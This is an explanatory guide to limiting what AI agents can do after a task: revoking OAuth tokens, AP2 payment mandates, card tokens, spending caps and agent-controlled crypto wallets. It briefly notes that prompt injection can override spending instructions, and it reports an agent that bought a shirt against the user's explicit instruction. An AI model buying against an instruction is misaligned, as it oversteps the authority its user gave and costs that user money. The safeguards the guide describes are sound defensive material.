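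NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, and are meant for government agencies and cloud providers. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series on agents, followed on 27 October. The demonstration is still to come. The description of Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still called the project "planned", and on the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is for "Super Intelligence"), the centre was still inviting comments. For now, operators have general advice on tokens but no finished NIST guide to agent identity.

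The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that it had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question also came up repeatedly at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that maintains OAuth. Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A permanent identifier tied to a person would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but it could also let services combine their records of what that person's agents do. An identifier that lasts for one task would reveal less and be harder to trace afterwards.

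### Getting a cancellation to the service that matters

Revoking a credential early helps only if the service that the agent was using finds out.

The standard revocation request, defined in RFC 7009, contains the token and sometimes a hint about its type. The issuer checks that the token belongs to the program sending the request. An operator who finds a stray token but no longer has the program that obtained it must therefore usually use the issuer's settings page. The issuer also reports success if the token was already invalid or never existed, so a success response doesn't prove that the operator revoked the right token.

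Operators should cancel the refresh token first. Under the standard, an issuer that can cancel access tokens should then cancel those from the same grant. The issuer doesn't have to cancel the refresh token when an operator cancels only the access token, so anyone with the refresh token may be able to get a new access token within seconds.

Even a correct cancellation may not take effect immediately, because many services never check a token with its issuer. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes a widely used format for tokens that contain a set of claims, such as the user's identity, the scopes and the expiry time. The issuer can sign the token, and a service can then check the signature with the issuer's public key. Such tokens are called self-contained because the service reads the claims from the token itself. This is fast and works even if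 the issuer is offline.

A service that accepts self-contained tokens may not learn that one has been revoked. Suppose the issuer creates such a token at 10:00 that expires at 11:00, and the operator revokes it at 10:20. At 10:45, a thief presents the token to the web host. The signature is still correct and the token hasn't expired, so a host that checks nothing else will accept it. The revocation stops the issuer from renewing the access, but the token still works until 11:00, 40 minutes after it was revoked.

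One solution is token introspection, a standard that lets the service check with the token's issuer whether the token is active. Checking on every request catches a revocation almost at once, but it slows each request and makes the service depend on the issuer. Many services reduce the load by saving the answer for a few minutes, during which a revoked token can keep working.

An issuer can also replace its signing key. Once services stop trusting the old key, every token signed with it fails, including those of users who have done nothing wrong. In an ordinary replacement, the issuer keeps the old key valid until its tokens expire, so the replacement cancels no tokens early. According to Łaskawiec (2026), *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, NIST recommended both automatic key replacement and a way to revoke specific tokens in its draft token guidelines.

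The other solution is for the issuer to notify the services when access should end. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security notices to another. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of these notices, including those for a revoked session or a changed credential. If a company disables an agent after a leak, its identity system can send a signed notice to the e-mail and file-storage services, which can then end the agent's access before the tokens expire. Both sides must set up the connection in advance, and the receiving service decides how to respond. A small web host that issues its own API keys will probably have no such connection.

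Microsoft uses a similar method for some of its services. It says most notices take effect within 15 minutes, and because it can cut off access this way, it lets the tokens involved last up to 28 hours. The long expiry is reasonable only while the notices get through, so a service that doesn't receive them should not accept tokens that last that long.

### Why wiping the machine revokes nothing

Wiping an agent's computer has no more effect at the issuer than stopping its process.

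*Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026) gives an unusually well-documented example. Florescu, a software developer, rebuilt two computers from scratch in mid-May 2026, but an OAuth token that GitHub had issued to its command-line tool on 17 January was still valid. On 3 June, 137 days after the token was issued, an attacker used it to plant malicious code in five of Florescu's repositories and one belonging to an organisation. Two-factor authentication didn't prevent this, because a program that presents a token doesn't go through the login page.

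GitHub's logs confirmed which token the attacker used, but not how the attacker got it. Florescu suspects a compromised software package. The token belonged to a person's tool, not an AI agent, but an agent's token would have stayed valid in the same way. The case also shows that OAuth tokens aren't always short-lived.

Rebuilding the machines may even have made the token harder to deal with, because it removed the local copy that would have reminded Florescu that the token existed and left the attacker's copy untouched. An agent's credentials are best listed before anyone deletes its files.

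Larger breaches have followed the same pattern. In 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to reach its customers' data. Kolhe (2026) writes in *Identity and Authorization* that the tokens stayed active for months after the workflows that needed them ended, and that the breach affected more than 700 organisations.

Disabling an agent's identity at the issuer does more than deleting the agent's files, because the issuer then stops issuing it new tokens. Self-contained tokens already issued can still work until they expire, and keys from other companies are unaffected.

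### How long a leftover stays usable

The benefit of expiry is easy to calculate. Let *T* be the length of the task, *L* the lifetime of the credential and *R* the time until someone revokes it, with *L* and *R* both counted from the moment of issue. If the credential is issued as the task starts and revocation takes effect at once, it remains usable after the task for:

min(*L*, *R*) − *T*

The result is zero if the credential ends before the task does.

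Suppose an operator gives an agent a credential at the start of a 20-minute task, and finds and revokes it 12 days later. If the credential is an access token that lasts an hour, it expires 40 minutes after the task ends. If it is an API key that lasts 90 days, it stays usable for almost 12 days after the task, about 430 times as long.

Suppose the one-hour token came with a refresh token that lasts 90 days, and the operator forgot about it. Anyone with a copy of the refresh token could have kept getting new access tokens until day 12, so the access token's short lifetime would have made almost no difference. The result can even be slightly worse than with the key, because a self-contained access token obtained just before the operator revoked the refresh token could work for up to another hour.

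| What the agent left behind | What ended the access | Usable after the task |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token only | Expiry | 40 minutes |
| 90-day API key | Revocation on day 12 | 11 days, 23 hours, 40 minutes |
| 90-day API key that nobody found | Expiry on day 90 | 89 days, 23 hours, 40 minutes |
| One-hour access token and 90-day refresh token | Revocation of both on day 12, effective at once | 11 days, 23 hours, 40 minutes |
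| The same, but a self-contained access token outlives the revocation | Expiry, up to an hour after revocation | Up to 12 days and 40 minutes |

Some issuers cancel a refresh token if nobody uses it for a certain period. With a limit of seven days, an unused token would have expired before day 12. But if each use restarts the clock, a thief can keep the token valid by using it once a week. Issuers can prevent this by also setting a final expiry date that no renewal can extend.

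If an operator had revoked the 90-day key at minute 20, there would have been no further exposure, compared with 40 minutes for a token left to expire. Short lifetimes help because people forget to revoke access and agents crash before they can clean up.

These figures measure the opportunity for misuse, not the harm it could cause. A token that can only read the studio's opening hours is harmless even if it stays valid for 12 days, while one that can delete the whole site could be used to do so in the first minute. Narrowing a token's scopes therefore deserves as much attention as shortening its lifetime.

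### What short lifetimes cost

A credential that expires too early can stop a job in the middle. If an agent is moving a customer database and loses access after copying half the records, someone has to work out which records it copied. An agent that can't renew its own access may wait all night for its operator to approve a renewal.

Renewal avoids some of this but has to work every time. An eight-hour job needs seven renewals with one-hour tokens and 95 with five-minute tokens. With the shorter tokens, a brief failure at the issuer that would otherwise go unnoticed could interrupt the work. They also mean more traffic for the issuer and more code for the operator to get right. Cutting a token's lifetime from 90 days to one hour removes months of exposure, but cutting it from one hour to five minutes removes at most 55 minutes, which is seldom worth the trouble unless the access is especially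 dangerous.

Asking a person to approve every renewal creates a different problem. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of "consent fatigue", in which users who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. A user who approves 95 requests in a day is probably not checking any of them. Fisher and Galluzzo compare consent fatigue with attacks in which criminals keep sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person gives in.

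It is better to keep the refresh token in a separate program that the operator controls, and have that program supply the agent with access tokens one at a time. Giving the agent the refresh token would bring back the 12-day leftover. The operator sets a deadline for the task, with some margin. At the deadline, or earlier if the task is finished, the program stops supplying tokens and revokes the refresh token. An agent that crashes or leaks its files then leaves behind at most one short-lived access token. However, the program is an attractive target for attackers because it may hold refresh tokens for many agents, and if it fails, they all lose access. A small operator may reasonably decide that this setup is too complex for a monthly change to a website's opening hours, and create a one-day key each time instead.

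## Letting an agent pay without leaving it a standing right to spend

A permission to spend can outlast a task, just as an API key can, and an operator can limit it in similar ways, by restricting what it allows and setting when it ends. A card number given to an agent works at most online shops until the card expires, often years later, and so does any copy left in the agent's files. Safer arrangements keep the number away from the agent. The operator must then either approve each purchase or approve limits in advance, within which the agent can buy without further approval.

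### Approving every purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its personal agents, which it calls dots. The wallet holds card details rather than digital money. OpenAI describes it in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offered it first to US subscribers to its Pro plan.

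According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent nor the merchant sees its number.

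Each approval covers one purchase, so an attacker who takes over the agent the next day can't buy anything through it until the user approves again. But the token may outlast the purchase. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, and Constantin both mention an expiry date, but neither reports whether the token stops working after its first charge. A cautious user would keep checking the card statement for a while.

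This kind of approval protects the user less when the purchase is a subscription. A user who approves the first month has usually agreed to pay for the following months too, and nobody asks for approval again.

Approving every purchase also requires someone to be available. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, doesn't expect the safeguard to last. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". OpenAI itself expects users to eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent make purchases within them. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa also expects people to approve most purchases only at first.

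A purchase can also fail after the user has approved it. Some merchants' fraud filters reject legitimate agents by mistake, and other merchants block agents on purpose. Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. After a failed payment, it is worth checking whether the merchant took the order before letting the agent try another shop.

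### Signing limits in advance

Some tasks can't wait for a person to approve each purchase. Fortune gives Mastercard's example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a campaign, which could involve dozens of small purchases. The owner needs a way to tell every seller what the agent may buy, and the sellers need a way to check that authorisation.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for letting an agent pay without giving it a standing right to spend. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. Its central document is a *mandate*, a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay for. An *open mandate* sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not found yet, while a *closed mandate* covers one order. If the user is present, they can sign the closed mandate directly, much as in ChatGPT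 Wallet.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also covers the case where nobody is present. Suppose the owner of the pottery studio wants a particular kiln shelf that two suppliers sell, and will pay up to $200 for it at any time in the next week.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The *checkout mandate* lists the shelf, the quantity and the two suppliers. The *payment mandate* sets the $200 maximum and names the card and the permitted payees. Both contain the agent's public key and an expiry time one week away.
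2. A separate program, which must not rely on a language model, shows the drafts to the owner. The owner approves them with a fingerprint, and the program signs them. It also puts a *hash* of the checkout mandate, a short code computed from its contents, into the payment mandate, so that nobody can pair the payment with a different set of conditions.
3. The owner leaves. Four days later, the agent finds the shelf for $185, and the supplier sends it a signed description of the order.
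4. The agent's software creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and signs both with the agent's private key. Each contains a hash of the supplier's order, so it is valid for that order only.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the company that supplies the card details, which AP2 calls the credential provider. The company checks the signatures and the owner's limits, and returns a payment token.
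6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that the order matches the one it signed and meets the owner's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and takes the money.
7. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt that records whether they accepted or rejected the mandate.

As with an access token tied to a private key, a stolen open mandate is useless without the agent's key.

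The agent's involvement in the first step is a weakness, because if it misunderstands the owner, it will draft the wrong conditions, and the owner has to notice this on the approval screen. Units of money need particular care. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read a limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would allow purchases a hundred times larger than the owner intended.

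### When an open mandate stops working

AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, but the expiry field is optional. In the documentation's sample purchase of a pair of shoes, the open mandates last one hour.

A short expiry also doesn't suit every job. An agent waiting for a price to fall may need a mandate that lasts weeks, but it may buy on the first day. In the kiln shelf example, the open mandates still have three days left after the purchase, so something other than expiry has to stop the agent from buying a second shelf.

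AP2 therefore allows an agent to present an open mandate again only after it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. The agent may try the other supplier if the first turns the order down, but not if the purchase succeeds or no receipt arrives.

AP2 puts the duty not to reuse a mandate on the agent's side. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject duplicates but don't have to, so enforcement may depend on the agent following the rule. Yet AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker. They assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, contains instructions that change its behaviour.

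As one safeguard, AP2 suggests keeping the private key in ordinary code outside the language model. That code can check each closed mandate and refuse to sign a second one. It needs a lasting record of what it has signed, because the agent may crash after sending an order but before the receipt arrives. A new session that had the mandate and the key, but not the record, could place the same order again. An operator choosing a credential provider should ask whether the provider keeps its own record of used mandates.

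An open payment mandate can allow repeated payments, either on demand or every day, week or month, and can cap how many are made. A separate condition can set a total budget, which requires the companies checking the mandate to add up earlier payments. AP2's examples use 12 monthly payments and a budget of $1,000. An operator who allows monthly payments but sets no maximum number, budget or expiry has created a standing right to spend, limited only by whatever maximum applies to each payment.

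#### Cancelling a mandate early

AP2 gives the user no standard way to revoke an open mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how an agent obtains a mandate, how a company checks it and what errors the company can return, but it includes no revocation request and no error for a mandate that the user has withdrawn. After a successful purchase, the agent is supposed to narrow the open mandate, often so far that the agent can't use it again, but this too depends on the agent's software.

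The underlying credential format has an optional field that can point to a list of cancelled credentials. AP2 allows mandates to include the format's other fields, so a company could use this one to make mandates revocable. But users couldn't rely on it, because AP2 doesn't require merchants or payment companies to check the list.

The documentation advises shopping agents to offer a way to manage active mandates, which it describes as "long-lived", and to notify users of purchases. That helps while the agent is working properly, but its button for cancelling a mandate is of little use if an attacker controls the agent. In that case, the user can ask the credential provider to refuse further payments or, if that fails, ask the bank to block the card. Deleting the agent's private key also works if no copy exists, which is hard to know.

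For now, expiry matters more for mandates than for OAuth tokens, because mandates lack the standard revocation message that OAuth tokens have. A series of one-day mandates would usually be safer than one month-long mandate, though the owner would have to sign more often.

### Tokens, single-use cards and spending caps

Most agents pay without AP2. Google's sample programs for the protocol only simulate the payment companies. In the meantime, operators can get some of the same protection from limits that card networks, banks and shops apply.

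A spending limit must be enforced outside the agent. An instruction to spend no more than $50 is part of the text that the model interprets, so prompt injection can override it. A bank can decline a charge above $50 whatever the model does. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that, under an arrangement the two companies announced in June, Visa ties each card token to a specific agent and authorises payments in real time. If another agent presents the token, Visa has grounds to refuse it.

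A single-use card number is simpler. The bank or card company creates a number that closes after one payment, so any copy left in the agent's files is useless after that. It works for a one-off purchase, such as the photographs for the studio's website, but not for monthly hosting, because the second charge would fail. It can also cause trouble with shops that split an order into several parcels and charge for each.

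Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that FIS, a company that processes payments for banks, proposed virtual cards made specifically for agents. Each card would have a spending limit, a list of approved merchants and automatic expiry. Such a card would suit the coffee shop's advertising campaign, which needs several purchases from a few known sellers before a fixed date.

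Walmart announced Agent Profiles in October and planned to launch them in November. Customers would be able to require approval for an agent's purchases or set a spending cap. The cap would apply only at Walmart, so a customer who uses ten shops would have to set and remember ten caps.

Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let outside agents read account information but block them from moving money, so an agent can't keep the power to transfer money after its task ends. But an agent can still charge a card that one of these banks issued, so customers still need to limit what it can do with the card.

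| Permission | What it limits | What ends it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet token | One approved purchase | The token's expiry date | The card network or the bank that issued the card |
| Single-use card number | One payment | The first charge, or expiry | The cardholder or the bank |
| Agent card proposed by FIS | Amount and merchants | Automatic expiry | The bank that issues it |
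| Stripe payment token | $100 a month with each provider, by default | Cancellation; Cloudflare mentions no end date | Stripe; the customer can also cancel the service it pays for |
| Walmart Agent Profile | Each purchase, or total spending at Walmart | A change of settings; Cross reports no end date | The customer or Walmart |
| AP2 open mandate | The conditions the user signed | Expiry, if set; normally also a successful purchase | The credential provider can refuse payment, but AP2 has no revocation message |

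For a single purchase, an approved token or a single-use number leaves the agent with the least ability to spend afterward. Stripe's token is the most convenient option for services that have to keep running, but it is also the most likely to let payments continue after everyone has forgotten about it.

### What a monthly cap adds up to

Stripe's default cap of $100 a month per provider sounds low. But suppose the studio's agent uses Stripe Projects to sign up with four providers during a busy afternoon, and the owner forgets all four for six months. If *n* is the number of providers, *c* the monthly cap and *m* the number of months, the cap allows charges of up to:

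*n* × *c* × *m* = 4 × $100 × 6 = $2,400

No provider has exceeded its cap, so the caps have not blocked any charges. A monthly cap limits how quickly money can leave the account, but total spending keeps growing until someone cancels.

The table compares this with two other limits for the same four providers. It shows the most that all four together could charge.

| Limit for each provider | After one month | After six months | After a year |
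|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a month, no end date | $400 | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| $100 a month, ending after one month | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| $100 in total, no end date | $400 | $400 | $400 |

The bill would probably be much smaller. Four subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $480 over the six months. But Cloudflare and other providers can bill by usage, so a fault in the studio's software, or a stranger with a leftover API key, could push the charges towards the cap. The $2,400 is therefore a fair measure of what the owner has put at risk.

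Cloudflare suggests that customers who raise the $100 limit set budget alerts. Alerts notify the owner of spending but don't stop it, and they are of little use if they go to a mailbox that only the agent used. For a task with a known end, the operator should first look for an end date or a total limit, and treat the monthly cap as a backup.

### Why cancelling the card may not cancel the bill

The four subscriptions are agreements with the providers, so they normally continue until someone cancels them, even if the owner cancels the card. When the next charge fails, a provider may try again, send an invoice or suspend the service. Depending on the provider's terms, the owner may still owe for the months between cancelling the card and cancelling the subscription.

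Services that bill by usage charge customers after the usage occurs. The studio might use a database heavily in November and receive the bill in December, so it would still owe the money if it removed the card on 30 November.

Replacing a card may not stop the charges for an unwanted subscription. Card networks run services that send the new card's details to merchants that had the old one on file, so that customers don't lose their subscriptions when a card expires or goes missing. Payment tokens can also carry over to the new card.

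Some providers won't let a customer remove a card before cancelling the subscription. According to OpenAI's *How can I delete or remove my payment method?*, an active subscription or an unpaid invoice can prevent removal, and after a customer schedules a cancellation, the card may stay on file until the cancellation takes effect. Other providers have different rules, but cancelling the subscription and paying the last bill before removing the card makes sense with any of them.

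A mandate can also expire before the commitments made under it. If an agent uses a one-hour AP2 mandate to buy a year of hosting in monthly instalments, the studio is still bound by the year's contract after the mandate expires. Before approving a mandate, a person should also check how long any commitment would last.

### Authorised purchases that nobody wanted

Even a perfect record of permission doesn't show that the agent made a good decision. In Wagman's example, a family asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The family has authorised every payment and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

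Existing protections fit this case poorly. ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but nothing here was defective. Wagman accepts that current dispute procedures may sometimes help, but they don't clearly establish who bears the loss when the agent judged badly. Cross reports that the loss falls on the merchant by default, under card rules written for human buyers. That seems hard on a hotel that supplied the room the agent booked. Quartz (2026) reports that banks and merchants were already worried in June about agents overspending, buying the wrong items and making purchases that customers later dispute.

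AP2's designers reply that the conditions in a mandate limit the damage if an agent chooses badly, because the merchant and the payment company will reject anything outside the limits the user signed. This is a good answer to the fear of an unlimited loss. In Wagman's example, the limits would keep the bill to $5,000, and conditions that allowed only flights on the right dates would also have prevented the first mistake.

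AP2 handles the rest of the example less well. Apart from price, payee and timing, its standard conditions mostly concern which items the agent may buy and from which merchants. None covers refunds or the distance from a hotel to the beach. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage". The agent would have to turn that wish into a list of acceptable tickets, and it could misjudge which ones qualify.

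#### Putting more of the user's wishes into the mandate

Wagman first proposes recording priorities, acceptable trade-offs and the points at which the agent must ask, for example before it buys anything nonrefundable. AP2 allows companies to define new conditions, but each needs a precise rule that software can check, and a company that doesn't recognise a condition must reject the mandate. "Nothing nonrefundable" could become such a rule quite easily if airlines and hotels agreed on a label, but "a relaxing hotel" could not. More detailed mandates would therefore catch more mistakes, but they would also lead to longer approval screens and more rejected purchases.

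They would also help only where the merchant asks for a mandate. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. It can because the user gave it access to a shopping account weeks earlier, and the retailer sees a valid token but not the new instruction. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of those records connects the charge to the task.

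The shirt purchase, unlike the holiday, is a failure of authorisation, so better mandates could prevent it. Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user, the agent and the task, limits specific to that task, and a check before each action. The records should connect across all the companies involved and reveal any later alteration. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. AP2 supplies much of what Luitel wants when an agent makes a purchase. Under UCP, a related standard for online shopping, a merchant that has agreed to use AP2 in a session must refuse any checkout without a mandate. But a retailer that has adopted neither standard would still sell the shirt to an agent using the customer's account.

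The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a single chain of evidence linking the user's request to the final charge.

#### Deciding in advance who pays

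Even with better evidence, current law is unsettled on who should bear the loss. Wagman proposes deciding in advance, perhaps by assigning the loss to whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made companies that had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave those companies a strong reason to upgrade.

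The comparison is useful but makes the proposal look a little better than it is. It is easy to establish whether a shop had a chip reader, but much harder to establish whether the holiday went wrong because the family's request was vague, the model misread it or the airline's agent negotiated aggressively. An AP2 mandate doesn't settle this, since it contains the conditions the family approved but not the conversation that led to them. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates and receipts. An operator who may need to dispute a purchase should keep copies of both, along with the original request.

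Wagman also wants a duty of loyalty, with rules on whose interests an agent serves and how its provider discloses payments from merchants. At launch, OpenAI took no share of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet. If a provider later earned money from hotels, its agent could book a room under a valid mandate and within budget, and the user would have no way to tell why it chose that hotel. Disclosure would at least give the user a reason to examine the choice more closely before the cancellation deadline.

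No such rules are in force yet, so operators have to decide for themselves which purchases to delegate. The size of the payment is only a rough guide. A $300 purchase that the studio can return for a full refund may be better to delegate than a $60 ticket that it can't.

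## Giving an agent a wallet with its own funds

With a card or a mandate, the money stays in the owner's bank account until a merchant requests it. The bank can refuse the charge, and the owner can dispute it. A wallet whose private key the agent controls has no bank in between. Anyone with the key can send the money anywhere until it is gone, and the owner normally can't reverse a transfer.

A wallet can't lose more than it contains, so if the owner forgets one with ten dollars in it, the loss is at most ten dollars. A monthly cap doesn't limit the total this way, because charges can continue each month until someone cancels them. The wallet's protection disappears if the owner sets up automatic refills, which make the spending open-ended again.

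Most agent wallets hold *stablecoins*, digital money that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary currency at a fixed rate. Circle's USDC, for example, is worth one US dollar. A *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, lists the balances.

### Who holds the key

An ordinary wallet's private key never expires, and the owner can't change it as they would a password, because the wallet's address is calculated from the key. If a copy leaks, the only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before someone steals it. Most of what anyone can do later therefore depends on who holds the key at the start.

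The easiest arrangement to undo uses a *custodian*, a company that holds a wallet's keys for someone else and can freeze or move the funds. An account at Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, works this way. The agent can give orders, and Coinbase carries out the ones it accepts. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* that customers can set trading limits for an agent and choose which products it may use. Coinbase enforces these settings on its own servers, so a misled agent can't bypass them. After the task, the customer cancels the agent's access and keeps the money. But the customer depends on a company that can freeze the account for its own reasons or go bankrupt.

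An operator can instead keep the key and have the agent send its requests to a separate signing program. In a design published by MetaMask, a wallet company, the agent has a key that only identifies it. A second key, which the agent never sees, controls the money. The operator can reject the agent's key at any time and still spend the balance, but no company can recover the second key if the operator loses it and has no backup. Coinbase's *Wallet Types* describes an older compromise, in which Coinbase and the developer each held one share of the key and every payment needed both shares, so neither could take the money alone. The developer also couldn't export the key, and so needed Coinbase's help to leave.

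The riskiest place for the key is the agent's own software. An agent can create a wallet in seconds by generating a random key, but Base, a blockchain that Coinbase set up, advises against this. The key then appears in the agent's conversation, which other programs may store, and anyone who can read it can take the money.

Sealed hardware is meant to keep the key from everyone. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's administrators can't look into. Coinbase's *Security* describes one that runs on Amazon's servers and has no permanent storage, no way to log in and no connection to outside networks. This environment creates keys and signs payments, and only encrypted copies of the keys leave it.

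A person who can't read a key may still be able to use it. Coinbase's hardware acts on requests that carry the developer's "Wallet Secret", so an operator who has that secret, or a thief who finds it, can move the money after the task. Privy, another wallet company, adds a safeguard by having the hardware sign only payments that satisfy the wallet's rules. Some keys can also be taken out of the hardware. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* advertises key export for backups, and an exported key is as easy to copy as any other.

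A developer could also build a sealed wallet that accepts commands only from the agent's program. Nobody could then take the money back, and if the program stopped for good, the money would be stuck. Before funding a sealed wallet, an operator should find out whose commands the hardware accepts.

| Where the key is | Who can freeze the money | Who can recover access | Who can move the money after the task |
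|---|---|---|---|
| With a custodian | The custodian | The customer, by proving their identity | The customer, the custodian, and the agent until someone cancels its access |
| With the operator | The operator, by refusing to sign | The operator, from a backup | The operator |
| In the agent's software | Nobody who lacks a copy of the key | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |
| In sealed hardware | The provider, by refusing requests | The operator, if the provider offers recovery or export | Whoever has the secret that the hardware accepts |

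If a wallet holds a stablecoin, the issuer also has some control over the funds. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the coin, no matter who holds the key. Circle normally does this to comply with sanctions or court orders, so an operator who has merely lost control of a wallet shouldn't count on it. Blocking an address also doesn't move its funds, and Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, reports that Circle can't move a user's funds in its own agent wallets without the user.

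Product labels can be misleading about who controls a wallet. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", but the keys stay in Coinbase's systems and the agent doesn't hold its own. Coinbase also checks each transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks any that match. An operator may welcome both features.

### A second key with limits

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain. The computers that maintain the blockchain run the program whenever someone calls it. In a smart-contract wallet, such a program controls the money. The owner keeps the main key and can tell the program to accept a second key for limited spending. Developers often call the second key a session key, although it can easily outlast the session.

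Base calls its version a spend permission. Base lists its main parts as the owner's account, the address that may spend from it, the currency, the most that address can take per period, the length of the period, and a start and end time.

Suppose the owner of the pottery studio allows an agent $5 a week for four weeks. On Monday the agent asks for $3. The contract checks the address, the date and how much the agent has taken that week, and releases the money. A request for another $3 on Tuesday fails, because the total would be $6. Over the four weeks the agent can take at most:

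4 × $5 = $20

The limit is part of the contract, so prompt injection can't change it, though a bug in the contract could. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time, so the agent could take $5 in the last minute of one week and another $5 in the first minute of the next.

The owner can cancel the permission early by signing a revocation with the main key. According to an early version of Coinbase's documentation, only the owner can do this, and it disables the permission permanently. Unlike a self-contained access token, the permission stops working as soon as the ledger records the revocation, because the contract checks its record at every withdrawal. An owner who has lost the main key can't revoke the permission and has to wait for it to expire.

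Base's permission has no field for approved sellers, so it limits how much the agent can take but not where the money goes. The short-lived keys that Stablecoin Insider describes can be restricted to particular contracts, but the developer has to write those rules.

The permission's limits also apply only to the owner's account, and the contract sends each withdrawal to the agent's own address. If the agent withdraws $5 on the last day and spends $3, the other $2 stays at that address after the permission ends, and the owner can't get it back by revoking the permission.

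### An x402 payment from request to settlement

Many agent wallets can pay through x402, a standard that lets a website charge a program for a single request. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. Coinbase created x402, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation now hosts it, with about 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

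Suppose the studio's agent buys one of its background photographs this way, for $3:

1. The agent's software asks the photographer's server for the file.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable price list. It gives the amount, the currency, the address to pay and the blockchain to use.
3. The agent's software checks the price against any limits and asks the wallet to sign an authorisation. This allows one transfer of $3 to that address, and it expires soon if nobody uses it.
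4. The software repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a *facilitator*, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers. The facilitator checks the signature and confirms that the wallet holds enough money.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain. Once the ledger records it, the photographer has the $3. This is *settlement*.
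7. The server sends the photograph, along with a reference to the transfer.

When an agent buys a photograph through x402, the photographer has no card number to charge again and no customer account to close. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper presents this as a main attraction, because an agent can try dozens of services for a few cents each without registering anywhere. The operator then has one wallet to deal with, instead of dozens of accounts and API keys to track down. But that wallet's key can spend the whole balance, and x402 has no equivalent of a card dispute if the photograph is the wrong one.

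In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues also propose a deferred scheme, in which payment comes after the request. An agent could then stop running while it still owed money.

The x402 standard is well suited to very small payments. Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments* notes that these can be worth less than a cent, where a card fee would exceed the price. The Defiant, a news site on digital finance, cites a count of 160.6 million x402 transactions worth $41.2 million in total, an average of about 26 cents. The count includes tests and repeated calls, so it overstates how much agents have bought.

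### What Cloudflare and Base offer

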